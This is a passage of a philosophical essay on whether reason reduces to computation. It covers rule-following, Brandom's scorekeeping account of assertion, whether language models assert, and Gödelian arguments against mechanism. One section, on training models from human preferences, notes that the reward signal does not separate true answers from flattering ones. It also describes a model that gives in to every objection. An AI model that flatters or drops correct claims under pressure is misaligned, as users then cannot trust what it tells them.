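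The mechanistic account of computation, associated with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, also draws on how a system's parts work together. Calling one voltage "1" and another "0" is arbitrary, but whether 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts count as the same digit depends on whether the rest of the circuit responds to them in the same way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) uses this difference to separate labelling from grouping. Unlike a label, a grouping can be wrong about a system, because it may predict effects that don't occur when someone changes a voltage.

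Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reply that the choice of description still matters. Their example is a simple logic gate.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
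| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes "and" on the first reading and "or" on the second. Chalmers's test can't rule out either reading, since both correctly predict what the gate would do with any input.

Mechanists can say that the two readings only swap labels. A case from the philosopher Oron Shagrir is harder for them to answer. Suppose a gate has three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If medium counts as low, the gate computes "and". If medium counts as high, it computes "or". The two groupings are different, but both predict the gate's behaviour correctly. The mechanist's best answer is that the rest of the machine determines which grouping is correct. For example, if the next component responds only to a high voltage, it treats medium and low alike. But a gate on its own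 has no next component, and a larger machine's final output may raise the same question.

The physical facts rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. They allow more than one description in simpler cases, though Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer descriptions fit as a system becomes more complex. The physical facts do less to settle what a system's states stand for. In another of Bishop and Nasuto's examples, a chess program is used unchanged to control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, where nobody is playing chess.

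### Plus and quus

Even if everyone agrees that a machine's displays stand for numbers, they can still ask which function it computes. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke invented a function called "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
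| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. If a machine has worked through all of them correctly and no others, its record fits both functions equally well.

The obvious way to tell whether an adding machine is computing addition or quus is to look at its dispositions. If it would show 125 for 68 and 57, it isn't computing quus. We could also open it up. An ordinary adding machine handles every column of digits in the same way, and nothing inside it checks for 57, so we have good reason to expect 125 before anyone presses the keys.

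But dispositions don't single out addition either. A machine with an eight-digit display may give 00,000,000 for 99,999,999 plus 1. Many functions match addition on every sum the machine can handle and differ on sums that are too large for it. The machine can also malfunction, like the jammed machine that gave 8 for 3 plus 4. If it jams every time, its dispositions, taken literally, imply that it computes some strange function perfectly rather than that it adds badly.

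A defender of dispositions can appeal to what the machine would do if it had an endless display and gears that never wore out. But we could extend the machine in many ways, and to choose the one that keeps giving correct sums, we have to assume that it is an adder.

The designer's intention is a better standard. She meant to build an adder, so 8 is the wrong answer. People normally judge calculators this way, but the standard then comes from outside the machine. Kripke's question also applies to the designer. What makes it true that she meant plus, when she has only ever done a finite number of sums? A written definition wouldn't settle this, because its symbols can also be interpreted in more than one way. Trained networks add another difficulty, because their designers choose a training objective but usually don't intend any particular internal procedure. Other philosophers look for the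 standard in a history of selection or, like Robert Brandom, in people's practice of holding one another to what they say.

So a machine's dispositions and structure can rule out quus, but they don't determine which of its outputs are mistakes. The same is true of people, who are also finite and sometimes forget to carry, so if this showed that no machine adds, it would also show that no person does. It is still a problem for a reductionist who wants to explain norms by computation, because saying that something computes *addition*, and sometimes gets it wrong, already relies on a norm that has to come from somewhere else.

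### The abstraction fallacy

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Google DeepMind researcher Lerchner (2026) uses the point about observers to argue that no program could produce consciousness. He says that voltages vary continuously and become symbols only when someone sorts them into a finite alphabet. The same sequence of voltages could, for example, stand for a melody, that melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. He argues that whoever does the sorting (the "mapmaker") must already have concepts, and that concepts come from experience. Computation therefore depends on a conscious mapmaker and can't produce one. He uses "abstraction fallacy" to mean treating the computational description as if it were the physical process.

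Much of this predates 2026. Bishop and Nasuto trace it to Alfred Korzybski's 1933 remark that the map is not the territory, to Searle, and to Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who argued in 1986 that a computation gets its meaning from how people use it. Bishop and Nasuto agree that programs can't produce consciousness, which they think depends on the way living things maintain themselves. Like Searle and Lerchner, they don't rule out a conscious artefact.

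Ma and Kanai object that the melody example considers only a single sequence of states. A working computer has many possible sequences, and relabelling its states doesn't change how it would respond if someone altered one of them. A simpler objection is that people need concepts to describe a chip as computing, but the activity in the chip happens whether or not anyone describes it. Lerchner replies that the chip's material would then have to be conscious whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow, because a different program produces a different physical pattern of activity in the same chip, and consciousness might depend on the pattern.

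His conclusion is about consciousness, and he expects highly capable AI to arrive as a tool that feels nothing. Of his premises, only the claim that nobody has the concept of red without having experienced red counts directly against machine reasoning. If all concepts were like this, a machine without experience would have none. But people reason very well about prime numbers, even though it is hard to say what common experience all primes give us.

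Chalmers's reply also works better for intelligence than for consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) list the objection that computation depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, while consciousness does not. It does seem odd that a pain now could depend on switches that nobody flips. This kind of dependence isn't odd for understanding, because a pupil who understands addition would have got other sums right too, and a teacher can test this by setting more.

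### What researchers find inside trained networks

Searle could leave his rule book vague because he meant the argument to cover every possible program. Researchers can now examine what a trained network does between input and output. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, and the network must use that information.

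The best-known test used a small network called Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. The probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Because a probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, researchers also altered the activity to "flip" a square. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

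This is strong evidence that the network keeps track of the board, but later work complicated this finding. Millière and Buckner report that Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. There is no evidence that it plays out future moves before choosing one.

They also describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained a network to trace variables through short programs, such as finding c when a is 7, b is a and c is b. Early in training the network used shallow shortcuts, but it later developed a procedure that followed the chain whatever the variables and values were. Shortcuts and a general procedure can give the same answers on many examples, as plus and quus do, but examining the network's internals can distinguish them. Results from language models trained on ordinary text are more mixed. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that such models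 can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but what they have learned about the world can override it when a conclusion follows logically but is false.

This evidence would not persuade Searle, who would call it more symbol manipulation. But it counts against the idea that a network's organisation exists only in an observer's interpretation, since changing the labels would not change which move Othello-GPT chooses. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because the network's internal map would fit any other game with exactly the same structure equally well.

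The experiments also leave open what makes an internal state mistaken. Suppose a model reads a sentence with a singular subject but predicts a plural verb. A probe shows that the model is in the internal state that usually goes with plural subjects. When researchers change it to the state that goes with singular subjects, the model predicts the right verb. The original state evidently caused the error, but it misrepresented the subject only if its function was to track whether the subject was singular. Millière and Buckner say that attributing such a function requires a theory of content, which usually bases the function on a history of selection.

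## Is acting on a reason more than conforming to a pattern?

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue about what it takes to draw a conclusion. In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise picks out three statements from a proof by Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
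- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles tells him that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, and asks Achilles to write it in his notebook as a further premise, C, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds D, which is that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E, and so on. Some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

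The Tortoise accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion. If people had to accept a further premise that a conclusion follows before they could draw it, they could never draw any conclusion. Bertrand Russell used the puzzle in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) to show that logic needs a separate principle that lets us drop a true hypothesis and assert what it implies. Accepting that A and B imply Z is different from asserting Z because A and B are true. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

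Carroll's regress is no reason to think that machines can't get from premises to conclusions. A programmer can store A and B as data and build in an operation that goes from statements of that form to Z. The machine doesn't need another stored rule about when to apply the operation, just as Turing's adding machine doesn't need a second table for using the first. But a badly designed machine could go from A and B to "not Z" in the same way. Someone who infers Z does so because Z follows from A and B, and it is hard to say what this "because" adds to the fact that one state led to another.

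### Wittgenstein's pupil

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a similar regress about applying a rule. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2 each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain that "add 2" means writing the next number but one, but the pupil could misapply this explanation as well. (Kripke's "quus", from the previous section, is a development of this example.)

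If following a rule always meant interpreting it first, each interpretation would itself need interpreting. In a passage McCullagh quotes, Wittgenstein concluded that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". This grasp shows in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases.

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, applies this to computers. He argues that a program's internal states are like interpretations, so no internal state could amount to following the rules of a language. The argument counts against the idea that understanding a rule consists in storing a formula for it, but it is much weaker against a neural network, which doesn't usually work by consulting a formula. It also applies to brains, since looking inside the pupil's head wouldn't tell the teacher that 1,004 was the wrong answer unless she already knew what he was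 supposed to write.

### Regulism and regularism

The American philosopher Robert Brandom uses both regresses in *Making It Explicit* (1994) to reject "regulism", his name for the view that norms are explicit rules. On this view, an act is correct if it agrees with a rule that someone has stated or could state. But people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so there must already be a norm for applying it. If that norm is another explicit rule, the regress begins. Brandom infers that some norms must be implicit in what people do before anyone puts them into words.

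"Regularism" is the view that norms are just regularities in behaviour, so acting correctly means doing what one usually does. This avoids the regress, but it leaves no room for a mistake that nearly everyone makes, as when most of the class forgot to carry the one. Regularists also have to say which regularity is the norm. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains that any finite series of acts fits infinitely many norms. The pupil who wrote 1,004 conformed perfectly to "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4". Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection, because someone can always redraw the pattern's boundaries to include whatever happened.

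Brandom took much of this from Wilfrid Sellars, his "philosophical hero" (Brandom 2018). Sellars held that to say someone knows something is to place them in "the space of reasons", the practice of justifying and being able to justify what one says. He also described a case between obeying a rule and happening to conform to one. A bee dances in a certain pattern because earlier dances like it led other bees to nectar. The bee has no idea of the pattern, but it is no accident that its movements fit it. Sellars thought children's first words are like this. A parent who knows the rules of English rewards and corrects a child until her speech fits them, long before she could know that there are rules. Later she learns to criticise other people's speech and her own.

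### Keeping score

Brandom holds that norms exist in a practice where people treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect. He cares most about the practice of assertion, in which each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to by making claims, and which of those claims they are entitled to make. He compares this to keeping score in a game, although there is no official scorer and the players' scores often differ.

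The content of a claim depends on what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. Most of these connections aren't matters of formal logic. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) points out that a logically valid inference, such as going from "p or q, and p and r" to "p", is reliable because it doesn't depend on what p, q and r are about. Someone who sees lightning and infers that it will soon thunder is making a material inference, which relies on what "thunder" and "lightning" mean and on what she knows about storms.

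Suppose Ruth picks an orange mushroom and says, "This is a chanterelle." She is now committed to its being a fungus, whether or not she has thought about it. Her claim also gives her some entitlement to say that it is safe to eat once cooked, but doesn't commit her to that, because somebody might have sprayed it with weedkiller. And her claim rules out its being a jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous mushroom of a similar colour. Brandom calls two claims incompatible if commitment to one takes away entitlement to the other.

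People normally treat a speaker as entitled to a claim unless they have a reason not to. If Ruth says she has found a chanterelle, Daniel can tell his brother that she has. If his brother asks how he knows, Daniel can refer him to Ruth, who became responsible for defending the claim by making it. Then Daniel notices that the mushroom has thin, separate gills and that Ruth took it from a clump growing on a stump. Chanterelles have blunt ridges instead of true gills, and usually grow from the soil.

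| | Is Ruth committed? | Is she entitled? | Can Daniel rely on her word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth makes the claim | Yes | Yes, by default | Yes |
| Daniel points out the gills and the stump | Yes | Not unless she can answer him | No |
| Ruth withdraws the claim | No | No | No |

Between Daniel's challenge and her withdrawal, Ruth is still committed to her claim but has lost the right to it, because his objection gives evidence for something incompatible with what she said. If he had only kept asking "How do you know?", she could fairly have asked him what reason he had to doubt her. Her withdrawal also means that she can no longer say the mushroom is safe to eat on the grounds that it is a chanterelle, and that Daniel ought to ring his brother.

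Brandom contrasts speakers like Ruth with a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. Even a parrot that was better than Ruth at telling mushrooms apart wouldn't treat "chanterelle" as a reason to say "fungus" or as a reason against saying "jack-o'-lantern", so on Brandom's account its squawk would be a reliable signal rather than a claim.

### Are norms patterns of social sanction?

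A naturalist, who wants to explain norms by the kinds of facts the sciences study, can agree that regularism fails and look for the pattern in how people respond to one another. Brandom himself gives the example of an imaginary community where people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. Even if most visitors forgot the leaf on most days, the norm would still exist, because the others would beat those who forgot it. Likewise, the pupils in the classroom regularly answer 32, but the teacher crosses it out.

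This is a considerable improvement because it explains how norms could have started among creatures with no words for them, and why they last. It also fits what we see when children learn to talk and count, which is largely other people encouraging and correcting them.

However, a teacher can mark a correct sum wrong. The naturalist can say that other people would correct the teacher, but a whole community can punish the right answer, as Hobbes recognised when he denied that agreement makes an account correct. The naturalist then usually appeals to how the community would respond if it checked more carefully, but "more carefully" seems to mean only "in a way more likely to get the correct result". The gerrymandering objection also applies here, because people have carried out only a finite number of punishments. If they have only ever beaten visitors in daylight, they may be enforcing a rule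 about leaves or a rule about leaves in the daytime.

Brandom doesn't think sanctions can explain norms in non-normative terms. A community might punish someone by taking away their right to attend a festival, but a right is itself normative. He also says that what counts is whether a punishment is deserved, not whether it happens, so on his view norms always rest on further norms. Critics have objected to this account. Joseph Heath, in *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, calls the opening chapter of Brandom's book one of its most unsatisfactory sections. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* raises the gerrymandering objection against Brandom's own theory. The objection is that if people create norms by treating acts as correct, he needs a way to say which norm they are applying without already assuming the answer.

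Naturalists therefore have a plausible account of how norms arise, but no complete account of what makes a norm the particular norm it is. Brandom explains in detail how norms work, but doesn't derive them from anything non-normative, which a reductionist would have to do. His arguments are good grounds for saying that nobody has yet reduced reason to regularities, but weaker grounds for saying that nobody could, because he leaves that derivation out.

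### Do language models assert anything?

If a user asks a language model for the capital of France, it answers "Paris". Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, observes that people use such answers to plan journeys and draw further conclusions, and that the model adjusts when they correct it. Such an answer looks very much like a move in Brandom's game, but philosophers who accept most of his theory disagree about whether it is one.

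According to Sambrotta (2026), who defends it in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, the article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that acting on a reason takes more than conforming to a pattern. Models produce reasons, respond to challenges and take back claims, but on this view they conform to the patterns of assertion without being bound by its norms. Sambrotta calls the result a simulation of assertion. Saying that a model follows rules because its output fits them would be regularism, which Brandom refuted.

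Sambrotta considers three other ways to describe what a chatbot does. One is that it speaks on behalf of somebody else, as a press officer does. He replies that there is usually no identifiable person or body for whom it speaks. But sometimes there is one, as when a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose instead that chatbots make "proto-assertions", like small children who have only partly learned what asserting involves. Sambrotta rejects this because he thinks models respond to a different kind of norm, about which words go together. He is more sympathetic to Fintan Mallory's suggestion that users engage in make-believe, treating the text as if someone had asserted it. Sambrotta proposes the name "degenerate speech acts" for utterances that have the form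 of assertions but that nobody stands behind.

Tinto (2026), in *Beyond Observable Performance*, reaches a similar conclusion from Kripke's discussion of rules. Tinto argues that even if meaning depends on public practices instead of private mental facts, a model that meets the outward criteria for understanding doesn't understand unless it takes part in those practices.

According to *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, models' words mean nothing because the models lack the right intentions. Others think Brandom's theory suits language models well. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that Brandom explains content by the role of sentences in inference, so someone who accepts his theory needn't first find out whether a model has a mind. They add that a model learns how expressions relate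 to one another without being given the objects they refer to, and they propose that truth for a model is a kind of consensus, shaped partly by people's feedback. Their argument supports the claim that the words have content better than the claim that the model asserts them. An old railway timetable has content, and one can draw inferences from it, but it doesn't assert anything.

Ryan Simonelli's "Sapience without sentience" (2026) also takes an inferentialist approach. Brandom uses "sapience" for conceptual understanding and "sentience" for the awareness that animals have. Sambrotta cites the article among recent proposals that there could be sapience without sentience, and replies that models lack any accountability for what they say, as well as feeling.

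Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reject the contrast between simulated and real reasoning. They discuss models trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Such a model can try an approach, find an error in it and use what it has already written to try something else. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think the description once fitted but no longer does, because these models, unlike parrots, learn from their own utterances. They still regard the models' reasoning as different from ours and as brittle, which they attribute to a lack of experience and common sense.

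Reductionists point out that a simulated sum is a real sum, but an actor who says "I do" in a wedding scene hasn't married anyone. If reasoning is like adding and asserting is like marrying, Kempt and Lavie could be right that models reason while Sambrotta is right that they don't assert. Sambrotta couldn't accept this compromise, because he thinks a sentence has content only within a practice of making and defending commitments. But someone who finds it obvious that a model has worked through a proof has a reason to doubt that content depends so heavily on standing in such a practice.

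### What would give a model standing?

Developers correct models during training, which might seem to bring them into the practice in the way that a parent's corrections bring in a child. One common method begins by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, and Arai and Tsugawa set out the quantity that its training makes as small as possible on average:

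loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer two points lower. Developers then use the reward model as the grader in reinforcement learning, and penalize the language model if it drifts too far from its earlier behavior.

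This calculation doesn't record why people preferred an answer, so a rater who chose it because it was true has the same effect as one who chose it because it was flattering. Training can therefore make a model's output fit a norm without giving the model any grasp of the norm. Sambrotta also claims that the norms a model learns are only statistical, even after fine-tuning, which seems wrong. A rater who rejects an answer because it is false is judging its truth, not how often its words occur together, and Kempt and Lavie describe training in which a program checks whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct. A trained model is more like Sellars's child at an early stage, whose speech has its pattern because someone was applying a standard. Sambrotta's dismissal of "proto-assertion" depends on denying this.

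A model's ability to retract a claim is better evidence if it retracts the right claims at the right times. Someone who says "You're right, I'm sorry" to every objection isn't keeping track of what they are entitled to claim. Ruth should withdraw her claim about the chanterelle when Daniel mentions the gills, but not when he merely repeats himself, and if she withdraws it, she should give up the soup too. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried a similar test on a single answer from Claude. Muhammad read the answer as a set of commitments, then presented a finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but Muhammad concluded that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". One answer tells us little about models in general, but it does show that a philosopher can turn Brandom's notion of entitlement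 into a test.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) denies that any such test could settle the matter. He holds that having a commitment means having a standing in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and that no behaviour can prove you have that standing. At present, he says, people do all the assessing and bear all the responsibility. But if standing depends entirely on how others treat you, a community can remove it by refusing to recognise it. Athenian courts generally accepted evidence from slaves only under torture. A slave who said that the well was dry because the bucket had come up empty was still giving a reason, whatever his standing in court. So either something about the slave made the community's refusal a mistake, or giving a reason doesn't require this kind of standing.

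Holding machines to account is a more practical problem. Sambrotta argued in the 2023 paper that we can't hold them responsible, because they can't appreciate punishment or reward. This may be true of blame and prison, but the basic sanction in Brandom's game is that people stop taking your word for things, which needn't hurt. This sanction does require that the claims belong to someone. Ruth and her friends will remember the mushroom next autumn. But a model without memory of past conversations has no record of what it withdrew in them, and the same parameters may be producing opposite claims for two users at once. It isn't clear whether the commitment would belong to the model, the conversation or the company.

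Leighton argues that models are sensitive to norms, because they follow them and repair their mistakes, but aren't responsible for keeping them, because they don't treat their claims as their own commitments. He warns that confusing sensitivity with responsibility could let developers and the institutions that use models avoid answering for the harm they cause. This is a good reason not to shift blame onto a machine, but it leaves open what it means to treat a claim as one's own commitment.

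Taking oneself to be bound by norms can't consist in accepting a further statement such as "I am bound by the norms of assertion". A model can easily produce that sentence, and so could Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts each added premise without drawing the conclusion. If taking oneself to be bound meant endorsing an explicit rule, Brandom's argument against regulism would apply to it, for people as much as for machines. It therefore has to be something practical, such as checking one's own claims when nobody has objected, refusing a correction that is itself mistaken, and holding others to the same standard. A critic can object that in a machine this would only be a more elaborate regularity, but it is a regularity in people too, and Brandom's theory gives no reason why others could interpret a person's behaviour as answering to norms but never a machine's.

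The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a middle view of present models, which Belshaw reports in the title of *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*. Even the firmer critics mostly limit their claims to current machines. Sambrotta allows that future systems might have rights and responsibilities, and Fenoglio leaves open whether new institutions could give a machine the position he describes.

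## Do the limits of computation show that reason exceeds it?

Every computer has provable limits, and some philosophers have argued that people don't share them. If they are right, reason can't be reduced to computation, however we answer the questions about meaning and norms in the last two sections. The best-known version of this argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

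The theorem is about formal systems. A formal system has axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, and both are so exact that a machine could check every step. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, a short set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. For every formal system there is a Turing machine that prints its theorems one after another, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on machines. Gödel's reasoning goes roughly like this:

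1. Give every statement and every proof in the system its own number. "This is a proof of that" then becomes a relation between numbers, like "is a factor of", and the system can express it.
2. Construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true if and only if no number belongs to a proof of G. In effect, G means "this statement has no proof in the system".
3. Suppose the system proves G. That proof has a number, and the system can confirm by arithmetic that it belongs to a proof of G. The system then also proves that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G, and so contradicts itself.
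4. So if the system is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, G has no proof in it. In that case G is true.

Any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic therefore has at least one truth it can't prove. Adding G as an axiom doesn't fix this, because the enlarged system has its own unprovable statement. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

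### Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J.R. Lucas concluded in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that minds can't be machines. He describes the argument as a game in which a mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, specifies a machine that is supposed to be equivalent to Lucas's mind. Lucas works out which formal system the machine corresponds to and constructs the statement G for that system. The machine can't prove G, but Lucas can see that it is true. If the mechanist adds G to the machine, Lucas does the same to the new machine. He can even do it to a machine with a built-in routine for adding such statements forever, because a finite rule must describe the routine.

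Turing had already objected that nobody could defeat all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to, because the mechanist has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can do, and Lucas then only has to find something it can't do.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the methods that all mathematicians share rather than to one person's mind. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) repeats his conclusion that mathematicians don't find truths with "a knowably sound algorithm", where "sound" means it never yields a falsehood.

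### What the mathematician can actually see

The argument fails because of the "if" in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the machine can prove this too. To do better, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. We have good reasons to think that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, but a machine equivalent to a mathematician's mind might be as complicated as her brain, and she might be unable to tell whether it was consistent by studying its program.

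It can be hard to tell whether even a simple system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, imagines adding the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to Peano Arithmetic. The enlarged system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was, so Lucas could not have said whether that system's G was true. Someone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could do something no Turing machine can. Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, because that is what he is trying to prove.

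Lucas replies that people contradict themselves by mistake rather than as a policy, and that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is about people. To infer from it that the machine is consistent, he must also know that he is that machine. He might learn this from a brain scan, but then he would be using outside information, and Chalmers notes that a machine with the same information could draw the same conclusion without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

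Penrose argued in 1989 that mathematicians don't obey obscure rules they could never understand, since they can break any proof down into simple and obvious steps. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield replied in *An undefended flank* that the program producing a mathematician's judgements could be far too complex for her to survey, even if every proof she accepts is clear. Similarly, people can tell at once that a sentence of their own language is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

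Logicians have confirmed that the argument has a gap. Koellner sets out axioms for what an idealised mathematician could prove, making them as favourable to Lucas as he can. William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that these axioms are consistent with her being a Turing machine, and Timothy Carlson later showed that they are also consistent with her knowing that she is one. The axioms rule out only that she knows *which* machine she is. Similarly, someone with a bunch of keys may know that one of them opens the door without knowing which one.

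### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which most of its reviewers missed and Chalmers thinks is better. A mathematician supposes that a system F captures all her methods of proof. She trusts those methods, so on this supposition F is sound. Adding the statement "I am F" to F gives a larger system that must also be sound, so its Gödel statement is true. The larger system can't prove that statement, but she has reached it using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F, which is all the larger system contains. So F doesn't capture all her methods.

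This argument doesn't require her to check F's program. Chalmers thinks the mistaken premise is that she knows her own reasoning is sound, because this leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. The contradiction arises from the sentence H, "I do not believe H." If she believed H, she would realise that she believed it, and so would also have to believe that H was false. If she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she can conclude that she doesn't believe H. But this conclusion is H itself, so she now believes H and has contradicted herself.

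Penrose answers that she can safely trust herself about a limited class of statements, those saying that some particular computation never stops, and that H isn't one of them. But the philosopher Stewart Shapiro argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* (2003) that the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on truth either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. Penrose's argument is harder to answer than Lucas's, but it hasn't shown that the mind is not a machine.

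### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. Suppose an idealised mind is equivalent to some machine and proves only truths. By Gödel's theorem, there is a truth the machine can't prove, so the mind can't prove it either.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think he had proved it. He thought a proof might become possible once logicians had solved certain paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. He also thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. And if some problems are unsolvable, he thought, mathematics can't be entirely our own creation, because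 a creator must know everything about what he has made.

Koellner shows that the disjunction follows from his axioms, although Avron (2020) lists several critics of it, including Koellner himself. One difficulty is that the mathematician in Koellner's axioms is idealised and knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Real mathematicians prove only a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a machine could print any finite list of theorems. So even if an ideal mind surpassed every machine, this wouldn't show that any actual person does.

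### Putnam on physics and Turing machines

Materialists often assume that if people are purely physical, they must be Turing machines. Putnam once assumed this too, but in his Gifford Lectures, published as *Renewing Philosophy*, he explains why it doesn't follow. A Turing machine can compute only some mathematical functions, called recursive functions, and nothing guarantees that every physical system changes over time in a way these functions describe. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards gave an example using the equation for waves in classical physics. A Turing machine could compute the wave's starting state, but not its later state.

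This qualifies Legg and Hutter's claim that a Turing machine could compute every law of standard physics, but it is still only a mathematical possibility. Nobody has shown that brains work this way, though Putnam notes that no theorem rules out building a physical device that does.

One might reply that such details are too fine to affect anything a person says or does. Putnam once accepted a similar argument, that an automaton could simulate people closely enough because they live for a finite time and others can perceive their words and movements only to a limited accuracy.

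Putnam came to think that this argument "proves too much and too little". It proves too much because it applies equally to the air around a wing, as the first section explained. It proves too little because it depends on our time being limited, while many defenders of computational models want to describe our underlying competence, which is what we could do with unlimited time and memory. Putnam concluded that the only way to find out whether computation explains human intelligence is to try to simulate that intelligence. He was pessimistic, mainly because people draw on so much background knowledge when they learn from experience.

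### Are minds too complex to model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computable model can capture a mind. Their argument depends on what they call complex systems, whose parts and boundaries keep changing. Outside energy drives these systems, their behaviour depends on their surroundings, and tiny initial differences can have large effects later. Living things have all of these features. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can model such a system accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour.

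In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) finds two arguments in the book. The first is that if our brains were computers, we could cope with complex systems such as weather, markets and other people only by modelling them accurately, which is impossible, yet we do cope with them. The second is that the brain is itself a complex system, so no computer could emulate it.

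Simon replies that the first argument depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as we would with accurate models, we don't cope. We don't know whether it will be raining on our street at three o'clock a month from now, so we pack both an umbrella and suncream. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping just means muddling through like this, a computer can do it too, using rules of thumb.

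His reply to the second argument distinguishes a type of mind from a particular mind. Forecasters can't predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can build a model that produces realistic hurricanes. Likewise, perhaps no computer could ever make every choice that Simon himself would make, but a computer could still have human-level intelligence, because it would only need to have a mind of that type. Simon compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

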